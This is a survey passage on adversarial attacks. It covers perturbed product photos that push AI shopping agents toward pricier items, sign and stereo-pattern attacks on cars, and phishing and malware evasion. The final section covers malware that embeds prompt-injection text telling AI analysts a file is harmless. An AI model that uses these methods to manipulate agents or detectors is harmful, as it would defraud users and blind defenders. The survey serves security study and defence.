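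The paper's own attack therefore changes one object, either hiding it or adding one that isn't there, while keeping the features of the remaining patches close to the original. It produced valid but wrong decisions in more than 70 per cent of driving tests and about 64 per cent of robot-arm tests. In ordinary image description, it preserved 67 to 72 per cent of the other content, while two older attacks preserved 11 to 15 per cent. The attacker had the same image encoder as the target in these tests, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would transfer to a system with an unknown encoder. But they do show that success at replacing a whole description, as in the M-Attack tests, is a poor predictor of how often an attacker could control an agent's actions.

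Qian and Kang (2026) tested transfer directly in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, using agents that shop for a user. The agent receives a screenshot of a shop page with an expensive product and a cheap one, and an instruction such as "buy the cheapest". The attacker is a merchant who can alter only the expensive product's photograph, by up to 8 steps out of 255. The price beside it stays correct and readable.

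The attack, PriceBlind, alters an expensive product's photograph to make the surrogates more likely to choose that product's position on the screen, and to move the photograph's features towards the average for 500 cheap items. When it was used directly on the models inside two open-source agents, the agents chose the expensive product in 82 and 79 per cent of 200 simulated scenarios, compared with 4 per cent for both when the photographs were unaltered. For the first agent, random noise of the same size raised the rate to only 7 per cent, while a visible "Best Deal" label raised it to 32 per cent.

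The attack transferred less well to commercial models. It succeeded in 41 per cent of scenarios with GPT-4o, 39 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2 per cent for unaltered photographs. With one surrogate instead of two, it succeeded in only 9 to 13 per cent. All three models date from 2024, and the M-Attack results show that success rates can rise or fall considerably between model generations, so these figures are not estimates for today's shopping agents.

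The test also favoured the attacker. The merchant had to know how the page would look in the screenshot, including where the product would appear, but real shop pages change their layout. Each commercial model made a single choice from one image, whereas a real agent would go through several pages before paying.

Qian and Kang read the explanations that agents gave in successful attacks. In 45 per cent of them, the agent acknowledged the high price but still treated the product as a basic model or good value. In 30 per cent it ignored the price, and in 25 per cent it attributed a neighbouring product's price to the expensive product. Such explanations may not reveal the cause of a choice, but measurements inside one of the open models are consistent with them. Under attack, the share of its attention on the image rose from 32 to 58 per cent, and the share on the price text fell from 28 to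 11 per cent.

Because the correct price was still on the page, a separate check could catch the error. When an agent had to verify the price before acting, PriceBlind's success rate fell from 82 to 12 per cent, but the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages also fell, from 96 to 88 per cent. The check helped where o3's closer inspection had not, probably because it used evidence that the attacker couldn't alter.

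The attack's success rate also depended heavily on the type of encoder. In a small additional test, it fell from 82 per cent on CLIP to 52 on EVA-CLIP (a relative of CLIP), 45 on SigLIP and 39 on InternViT. An agent with an encoder unlike CLIP would probably have been safer against this merchant. That protection may not last if the attacker adds other kinds of encoder to the surrogates, as M-Attack-V2 did with some success against the GPT-6 models.

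## What happens to an attack between the file and the physical system?

In the tests on image services and chatbots, the attacker sent the altered file straight to the service. To attack a car's camera, the attacker has to print the altered picture or stick a pattern on an object, which the camera then photographs from distances and angles the attacker can't choose. Even if the model gets the picture wrong, the car may still behave correctly, because other software combines the model's outputs before acting on them.

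### The path from file to action

Printing is the first obstacle, since a printer can't reproduce every colour and gets others slightly wrong. Lighting then changes the brightness and colour of the print. Distance determines how many pixels the object fills, and the viewing angle distorts its shape. The camera adds noise and may miss very faint differences. Software then usually crops the picture and resizes it to fit the model, and may also compress it. A file uploaded to an online service doesn't pass through a printer or camera, but it is often still resized and compressed.

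More steps follow the model. In a self-driving car, a tracker links detections from successive frames, a planner decides what the car should do, and a controller operates the brakes and steering. A simpler driver-assistance system may only show the sign on the dashboard, but it still needs a rule for when to do so.

Fine patterns are the most fragile. Suppose software halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attack changed the four pixels by +16, −16, +16 and −16, the changes average to zero and disappear. If it raised all four by 16, the smaller image keeps the full change.

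### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed adversarial examples on Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They took the photographs in ordinary indoor light, with the phone pointed almost straight at the page. They then used software to crop the pictures from the photographs and ran them through the same network. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the network labelled correctly, using about 100 pictures for each method and changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

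| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 |
| Several steps | 28.4 | 49.0 | 72.9 |
| Several steps, towards the least likely label | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The attack that was most effective on the image files became the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks like this one depend on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy. Single-step attacks also transferred better between networks than iterative ones. An attacker who has the model's parameters but not the exact printer, light and camera is in much the same position as one who has only a surrogate model.

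They also applied single changes to the files and measured how often each one stopped an adversarial example from working. Changes in brightness and contrast stopped fewer than 5 per cent of the examples from the first two methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped far more, as many as 80 to 90 per cent of the examples from iterative methods. An uploaded adversarial image can therefore fail because the service compresses it.

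Testing the file first does not reliably identify examples that will survive. Keeping only examples that fooled the network with high confidence lowered the share that failed after printing from 12.5 to 5.1 per cent for the one-step attack, but raised it from 40.4 to 60.0 per cent for the ordinary iterative attack.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a camera in a moving car captures a sign from many distances, while these photographs were taken from only one. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and tested them on a detector, a model that locates objects in a scene as well as naming them. From half a metre away, the detector found 29 per cent of the signs altered by an iterative attack, compared with 65 per cent of the unaltered ones. From one and a half metres, the attack had almost no effect: the detector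 found 27 per cent of the altered signs and 28 per cent of the unaltered ones. They left open whether an example could be made to work from most viewpoints.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many possible views instead of the result for one file. For a chosen wrong label t, the attacker looks for the change r that solves

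minimise E[L(T(x + r), t)] + λ · E[d(T(x + r), T(x))].

Here T is a random change to the picture, such as a rotation, a shift or a difference in lighting, and E is the average over all the changes the attacker expects. The first term is low when the model gives the label t in most views. The second measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets its weight. In each round, the attacker draws a sample of random changes, computes the gradient through each and takes a step based on the average. Attackers use random resizing in a similar way to make an example depend less on one surrogate.

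The averaging removes patterns that work only in one exact position. Suppose a model is sensitive to alternating light and dark columns, each one pixel wide. A matching pattern of columns would fool it, but if the camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, every light column lands where a dark one should be and the effect reverses. The two effects cancel when averaged, so the search favors broader shapes that still work after a small shift.

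For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface and T includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues also allowed for camera noise and errors in a 3D printer's colours. They printed a turtle that Inception v3 was meant to classify as a rifle and a baseball it was meant to classify as an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 per cent of the photographs and a turtle in 2 per cent. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 per cent and a baseball in 10 per cent.

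Making an example robust to a wider range of views requires a larger change, and some of the altered objects looked visibly different from the originals. The method also doesn't guarantee robustness to conditions outside the range the attacker chose. The attackers had the network's parameters, so the experiment shows that an example can work in the physical world but doesn't show that it can also transfer to an unknown model.

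Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers. They optimised the sticker pattern over photographs taken in varied conditions and over simulated changes, avoided colours that a printer can't reproduce, and limited the pattern to a few patches that resemble graffiti. A classifier then classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 test positions, and in 84.8 per cent of the frames filmed from a car driving at up to 20 mph.

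That classifier was a much easier target than a production car. The researchers had built it to recognise 17 signs, and they used its parameters in the attack. They also cropped the sign out of every frame by hand, so the model didn't have to find it. When they cropped less precisely, the average success rate fell to 70 per cent.

Very faint adversarial patterns can survive printing if the attacker accounts for the printer's distortion, which *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) identifies as the main obstacle. When the optimisation included that distortion, with perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 steps, the printed images often reduced the model's accuracy to zero. The same images did poorly as files because their patterns depended on the distortion, so an attacker who checks such an image on screen could discard one that would have worked in print.

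### What the car does with the answer

Most studies of altered road signs counted the frames in which the model failed. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether the car would also fail to stop. They printed stop signs for five combinations of attack and detector, placed them beside a road and filmed them along the path of an approaching car. They measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance, then fed detections at those rates into a driving simulator with a full tracker, planner and controller. The simulated car made ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph.

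The attacks hid the stop sign from the detector in 45 per cent of frames on average, by the usual measure, and the best did so in 71.2 per cent. Yet the car never ran a stop sign. It needed about 15 metres to brake at 30 mph. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake.

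The measurements also show that the 71.2 per cent was misleading. It is an average over nine distance ranges, from 4 to 45 metres. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, the detector, YOLO v2, didn't find an unaltered sign either, so those misses can't be attributed to the attack. The average over the four nearer ranges is about 35 per cent. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

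The car was still vulnerable. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the sizes at which its camera would see the sign, the rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed largely because their designers had optimised them for the wrong part of the car's approach to the sign.

### A test on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on commercially sold cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from popular brands in the United States, and did not name them. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, with one car doing both, which gave five functions to attack.

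The researchers chose RP₂ (a version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE, the three published methods that had already hidden physical signs from models whose internals the attacker couldn't see. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three and checked them against the published results. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates. Three methods, two surrogates and five functions gave 30 combinations, and they drove past the sign three times for each.

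The tests were on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with the light level kept within a narrow range. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph, the limit on the roof. An attack succeeded if the car didn't show the driver a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign when passing it. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper, per cent | Functions fooled, YOLO v5 as surrogate | Functions fooled, Faster R-CNN as surrogate |
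|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three drives, and the rest never worked. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both worked against the stop-sign function of the same car. That car still recognised every altered speed-limit sign, and the other car with a stop-sign function recognised every altered stop sign.

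The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. RP₂ succeeded once despite having the lowest rate, and FTE, which had the highest, never succeeded, although its own paper had reported fooling one unnamed vehicle. The surrogate mattered as much as the method, since each of the two successful attacks failed on the same function when the researchers computed it on the other surrogate. An attacker without access to that model of car could not have known which method and surrogate to combine.

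Three drives are too few to rule out a moderate success rate. An attack that works 30 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The low speed probably also made it harder to hide a sign, because the car had far more time to recognise it than it would on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph.

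The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that all models of a brand behave the same way. They reported the results to the manufacturers.

### Signs that the car remembers

A design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation may partly explain the low rate. Once the car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To test for this, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary tracking of objects between frames typically drops an object within about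 three seconds.

Memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because one recognition anywhere on the approach is enough to defeat the attack. If a car examines 50 frames and an attack hides the sign in each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of hiding it throughout is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 per cent. To succeed even half the time, the attack would have to work on 98.6 per cent of frames.

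An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has the opposite advantage. One false recognition is enough, so a pattern that works on only 5 per cent of frames succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92,

or about 92 per cent. Real frames aren't independent, since the sign, the light and the camera hardly change from one to the next. If all 50 frames succeeded or failed together, hiding would work 95 per cent of the time and the false sign 5 per cent. Actual systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and they may also need several frames in agreement before they register a sign.

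Wang and colleagues therefore count chances to register a sign instead of single frames. Let d be the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, v its speed and τ the shortest time in which it can register one. The car then has d/(vτ) chances. At 30 mph it covers about 13 metres a second, so if it needs half a second to register a sign, a 30-metre approach gives it four or five chances. If researchers have measured an attack's success over n equal stretches of the approach, as f₁ to fₙ, each stretch contains k = d/(nvτ) of these chances. The success rates for the whole system are

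SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

for hiding a sign, and

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

for making one appear. An attack that always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other has an average success rate of 50 per cent. With memory, it never hides a sign and always makes a false one appear.

The gap between the success rates for hiding a sign and making one appear grows with the number of chances. If an attack works half the time at each of two chances, it hides a sign 25 per cent of the time and makes one appear 75 per cent of the time. With five chances at the same rate, the figures are 3.1 and 96.9 per cent.

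The researchers printed the three hiding attacks again and recalculated their success with these formulas, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and registration times of up to one second. The table compares the usual average with SysHA, both as percentages, first on the model used to compute each attack and then on six other public models.

| Attack | Own model, usual average | Own model, SysHA | Other models, usual average | Other models, SysHA |
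|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Two of the attacks did worse on the model they were crafted against than on the others once the calculation included memory. Each had a low success rate at some distance from the sign (RP₂ worked on only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres), and one low rate is enough to make the product of the rates low. The figures for other models are averages over six detectors, so a few detectors that an attack fooled at every distance could raise the average considerably.

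The same calculation reverses the ranking of hiding and appearing attacks. By the usual average, SIB's hiding form looked about three times as successful as its appearing form on its own model. With memory included, the appearing form succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time and the hiding form 45.1 per cent. On the six other models, the rates were 64.2 and 12.4 per cent. A false stop sign could make an automated car brake without warning, but the researchers tried only hiding attacks on the four production cars, so the 6.67 per cent figure does not measure how easily those cars would recognise a false sign.

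Memory can't fully explain the results on the road either. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The attacks may have transferred badly to most of the cars' models, as many attacks do between unrelated networks. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a possible major factor, and they couldn't inspect the commercial software to confirm this.

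### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

A car also has to judge how far away things are, and some vehicles and robots do this with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. Nearer objects shift more, according to

distance = F × B / shift,

where F is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With F at 1,000 pixels and the cameras 0.3 metres apart, a car 15 metres ahead produces a shift of 20 pixels.

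Repeated patterns such as stripes can confuse this matching because each stripe looks like its neighbours. If the stripes on the car ahead are 5 pixels apart in the picture, the software may match a stripe with the one next to it and measure a shift of 25 or 15 pixels instead of the correct 20. It would then place the car 12 or 20 metres away instead of 15.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which a team led by Sara Rampazzi developed with two Japanese universities. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such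 as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be sufficient.

The researchers tested the attack in simulations and with a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test site, where they also tried out defences. The September announcement gives no success rates, speeds or distances, so it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could cause a car to brake. The attack's advantage over altered road signs is that it exploits a difficulty different systems share in matching two pictures, so an attacker may not need a surrogate that resembles the target.

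Other work suggests that a repeated pattern still needs some adjustment to work outside a simulation. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures which misled depth software as files worked poorly as physical patches, and that leaving regular gaps between the textures made the patches much more effective, including against a commercial depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes tests in a simulator and on a vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. Under difficult conditions such as low light, patches optimised pixel by pixel caused almost no error, while the paper's own method, which doesn't adjust individual pixels, still caused an error above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

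*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack from a patch to the colouring of a whole vehicle. As Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle, Zhao and colleagues simulate how the object will look from different positions. They have to do this for both cameras at once, because a pattern that looks right from only one of them may not produce the intended shift.

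Unlike most adversarial examples, confusing stripes can also occur by accident. Rampazzi points out that a fence or any other row of evenly spaced objects can cause the same error, so the problem concerns ordinary road safety as well as security.

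## Do attackers outside research use these methods?

Criminals alter inputs to get them past machine-learning models, but the documented cases mostly involve simple changes made by hand. The only transfer attacks on commercial systems recorded in ATLAS are exercises by researchers, and researchers also ran the tests on production cars. Either criminals rarely need more elaborate methods, or they use them without being noticed.

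### What the ATLAS ratings measure

MITRE gives each technique in ATLAS one of three maturity ratings. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 version rates manual modification as Realized, and white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and black-box transfer as Demonstrated.

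The general entry for crafting adversarial data is also rated Realized. Cases of manual modification are enough for that rating because the entry covers every way of crafting an input, so the rating isn't evidence that criminals compute gradients.

The ratings don't measure how often attackers use a technique, since a single incident can make it Realized. A technique stays at Demonstrated until someone notices a real attack, works out how the attacker prepared it and reports it. Working out the preparation is particularly hard when it took place offline, because the defender has only the finished input, which may look the same whether the attacker computed it or found it by trial and error.

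### What phishing pages show

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated ones. The group included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, then a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

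They then looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to examine a web page, for instance by checking its logo or looking for a login form, and refers uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most frequently copied sites, and classed 9,174 of them as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these uncertain pages until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the others were unlike anything in the detector's training data, such as pages with a company's new logo.

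The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some used more than one. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20. They had left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades against software that reads text in images. The researchers concluded that gradient computations were unlikely to have produced the changes.

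ATLAS lists the same pages as an incident, so its entry and the paper are not independent evidence about how attackers behave. According to the entry, the altered logos got past the classifier that compares pages with known brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages. Later papers on network security are not independent evidence either. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no known attacker has used gradients.

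### Why simple methods are often enough

An attacker who wants money will normally choose the cheapest method that works. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of malware authors. They can buy or download tools that "pack" a program, hiding its contents from a scanner, so they have little need to optimise its bytes. Similarly, someone who has broken into a hospital's network to change a diagnosis can edit the patient's record more easily than they can alter a scan so that a model misreads it.

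Two frauds recorded in ATLAS used such methods to take millions of dollars. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California by getting past automated identity checks run by the company ID.me. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the matching wig in the selfie that the service compared with each licence. He collected at least $3.4 million. In China, two people used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax system's face recognition, and took $77 million through false invoices.

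Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, most of them from ATLAS, that people had presented as real-world or practical attacks on machine learning. The Chinese tax fraud was the only one that involved criminals. Academics or security researchers carried out most of the others, and they often chose goals that a real attacker would have little reason to pursue or could reach more easily by other means.

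Computation is only part of the cost of an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expense lies in building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, not in optimising an adversarial example.

A computed input also has to get past defences that don't examine its content. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers at Facebook. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth classifies the picture or text itself, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer generally can't tell which layer blocked them.

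Even specialists sometimes prefer to work by hand. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to change ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors, which returned a score for each page. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors by querying them, but dropped the idea when they saw that a rival had needed only a few hundred queries. Instead they used their knowledge of how web pages work, and finished in 42 days with 320 queries. The third-place entrant, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608. The rules rewarded teams for making few queries, which may matter less to criminals, but the contest shows that expertise can replace both gradients and queries.

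### How much the lack of reports proves

A sample of 100 pages can easily miss a rare method. If 1 per cent of evasive phishing pages came from gradient computations, the chance that a random sample of 100 would contain none is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. At a share of 3 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. So even if the two reviewers could recognise every computed page, their result would only make a share above 3 per cent unlikely.

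Apruzzese and colleagues probably couldn't recognise every page made with gradient methods, since they judged screenshots by eye and these methods can produce changes too faint to see. They accept that they can't be certain how any of the pages were made, and say the only way to be sure would be to ask the attacker.

A bigger problem is that they reviewed only pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attack worked so well that the detector classified the page as harmless with high confidence, no analyst would have seen it. Biggio and colleagues had advised attackers to aim for this by lowering a detector's score well below the threshold. The most successful attacks would therefore be missing from the sample, whether the phishers had computed them or made them by hand.

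Companies may also not be looking for these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants didn't know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning. A company that has never considered such an attack will probably record one as an ordinary model error.

Still, the lack of reports is some evidence that computed attacks are uncommon. Phishers also prepare their handmade pages in private, yet analysts find plenty of those. If computed attacks were common, some attackers would presumably do them badly enough to be caught, or leave their tools where investigators could find them. The cost argument is a separate reason to expect few, and together the two suggest that computed attacks were uncommon in everyday phishing in 2022. They are much weaker evidence about an attacker with time and money who needs one input to work once. Raff and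 colleagues see the greatest risk for governments, banks and companies whose models many customers build into their own products. They also expect attacking the model to eventually become the easiest option as companies fix their other weaknesses.

### What researchers have done to commercial filters

The exercises in ATLAS show what a motivated attacker could do. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security got malicious messages past Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote information about its scoring into the emails it processed, so the researchers could collect emails with their scores and train an imitation of the filter on them. The US National Vulnerability Database lists this weakness as CVE-2019-20634, as it would an ordinary software flaw.

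Raff and colleagues think the case needed no particular remedy, because Proofpoint's full system has other parts that the researchers didn't attack. They may be right about the overall risk, but those parts would have to catch the messages that the copied filter now missed.

Also in 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's malware detector, which customers install on their own computers, without using a surrogate. To avoid false alarms, the product included a list of legitimate software to trust. The researchers worked out what counted as trusted and assembled text that made the detector judge a malicious file harmless when they added it to the file. The same text worked on many different files, much as a universal perturbation works on many photographs.

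Raff and colleagues point out that Skylight had rediscovered the spammers' old trick of padding a message with innocent words. They report that Cylance's fix included making the model itself more robust. They see few alternatives to this for a product that anyone can buy and take apart.

In a third case, from 2021, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware models. They didn't have its parameters, but they knew which properties of a file it examined. That knowledge was enough to get most of their altered malware past it, which agrees with what Biggio and colleagues had found for PDF detectors eight years earlier.

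A more recent study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), describes a system in which computing the attack may have been the easiest option. With Google's permission, the researchers attacked Gmail's scanning of attachments. Gmail first checks a file for signs of known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify the file's type, so that Gmail can send it to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that may well miss malware that the PDF scanner would have caught.

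Gmail was using the same parameters as the version of Magika that Google had published, so the researchers could prepare a white-box attack on a free copy. They fooled Magika in 90 per cent of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file, and they got malware through the entire Gmail pipeline, sending it only to themselves. Google has since deployed a more robust version. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20 per cent of the time.

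Nasr and colleagues agree that attackers seldom compute gradients because other methods are usually easier. In this case the alternative was to disguise the malware well enough to fool a specialised scanner, which takes a lot of work. The attack also shows the limits of relying on several components. At Proofpoint, other parts of the system could still catch a message that one model had missed, but Gmail's specialised scanners depended on the router model to send them the right files, so a routing error could keep a file from the scanner meant to check it.

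### Why files and traffic are harder to alter than pixels

An attacker can change any pixel in an image slightly and still have an image, but one wrong byte may crash a program, and a network attack fails if the altered traffic no longer does what the attacker intended. In 2020 the security company McAfee investigated a flood of ransomware samples on VirusTotal, a service for sharing and scanning suspicious files. Someone had used an automatic tool to produce many variants of one original, and some could no longer run, although they still counted as members of the same ransomware family.

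Malware authors therefore look for parts of a file that don't affect what it does, such as comments or unused space. They can change those parts as much as they like because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a file that is still malicious after a thousand bytes have changed is as useful to them as the original. Someone altering an image, by contrast, can change every value, but only by a little.

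A further difficulty is that many detectors compute features from a file, such as the number of times it uses a certain function, instead of reading its raw bytes. An attacker can use a gradient to find feature values that would fool such a detector, but then has to build a working file with those values. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, gives the ability to build such a file as a condition for using gradient attacks on these detectors.

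The condition is hard to meet in network traffic, for example. Suppose a connection consists of 10 packets averaging 500 bytes, for a total of 5,000 bytes. An optimiser might find that changing only the total to 6,000 would fool the detector. No real connection could have those values, because 10 packets averaging 500 bytes always total 5,000. The attacker would have to send two more packets or make the existing ones larger, and either change might let the detector catch the attack again.

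The attacker also controls only one end of the connection. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) sorted the features in five public datasets by how much the sender controls them. The sender directly controls some, such as the number of packets sent, and can influence others, such as the rate of connections, only by behaving differently over time. The rest, such as the size of a reply, depend on the other computer or the network. The attacks in the study changed only features the sender directly controls.

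Li computed the changes on a surrogate made of decision trees and never queried the targets. The targets were seven language models, which received each connection as a written description, and two conventional detectors, LightGBM (also based on decision trees) and a small neural network. For each kind of target, the table gives the percentage of correct classifications that became wrong after a gradient-style attack, averaged over changes of 1 to 50 per cent of a feature's range.

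| Dataset | Features the attacker controls | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 28.6 | 32.0 | 0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.1 | 47.8 | 22.2 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 30.8 | 44.1 | 3.9 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54.0 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

Restricting the attacker to a third or half of the features didn't prevent transfer. The attack on language models still succeeded between 23.0 and 70.9 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, when every change was limited to 1 per cent of a feature's range. The choice of surrogate also made little difference in a smaller comparison on language models, where attacks using decision trees, a neural network and a linear model as surrogates all succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. The success rates against the neural network in the table may be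 low only because it had little in common with the decision trees used as the surrogate.

These results weaken the common argument that gradient attacks on network detectors are impractical because outsiders can't see a detector's gradients or query it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* relies partly on this argument. An attacker with a surrogate doesn't need the detector's gradients or query access, though Li's attacker had the public data used to train the surrogate and knew which features the targets used.

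The paper's other argument, that traffic features are constrained and depend on one another, still holds. Li didn't require the altered numbers to be consistent with one another, as in the example of the 10 packets, or check that an altered attack would still work. Some changes produced fractions of a packet. On NSL-KDD, rounding these to whole numbers reduced the success rate by 22 to 26 per cent for changes of 15 per cent or more of a feature's range, but had no measurable effect for the smallest changes.

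The rates in the table also include harmless connections that a target mistook for attacks. After the changes, the language models mislabelled between 39 and 78 per cent of the malicious connections. These errors include cases where a model mistook one kind of attack for another, which would still raise an alarm, so the share of attacks that would have gone unnoticed may be considerably lower.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

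Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. A tool extracts a file's readable text and passes it to the model, which judges whether the file is malicious or explains to an analyst what it does. Some malware authors now include sentences intended for the model, such as a statement that the file is harmless. The model receives the file's text together with the analyst's question, and may treat a sentence from the file as an instruction.

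ATLAS includes cases from outside research. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described Skynet, a piece of malware that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal. It contained a message meant to make AI models classify it as harmless. This is a form of prompt injection, with the same aim as older attacks on malware detectors. The program seemed unfinished, and the message didn't work on any of the models that Check Point tried.

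The fullest account is *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group, Talos. It describes 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the best techniques swayed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. Talos deliberately searches for such text, so the samples show that the practice exists but not what share of malware uses it.

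A 35 per cent success rate may make the message seem worth adding, since doing so takes almost no effort, but the message also makes the malware easier to find. It has to be in plain text, because an encrypted or scrambled sentence can't influence a model that reads only the text extracted from a file. Any scanner that reads the same text can therefore find the message. A malware author can reword it to avoid a search for one exact sentence, but it still has to read like a message to an AI system, and there is little reason for ordinary software to contain one. Fetterman advises defenders to keep using AI tools, but to build them so that they treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

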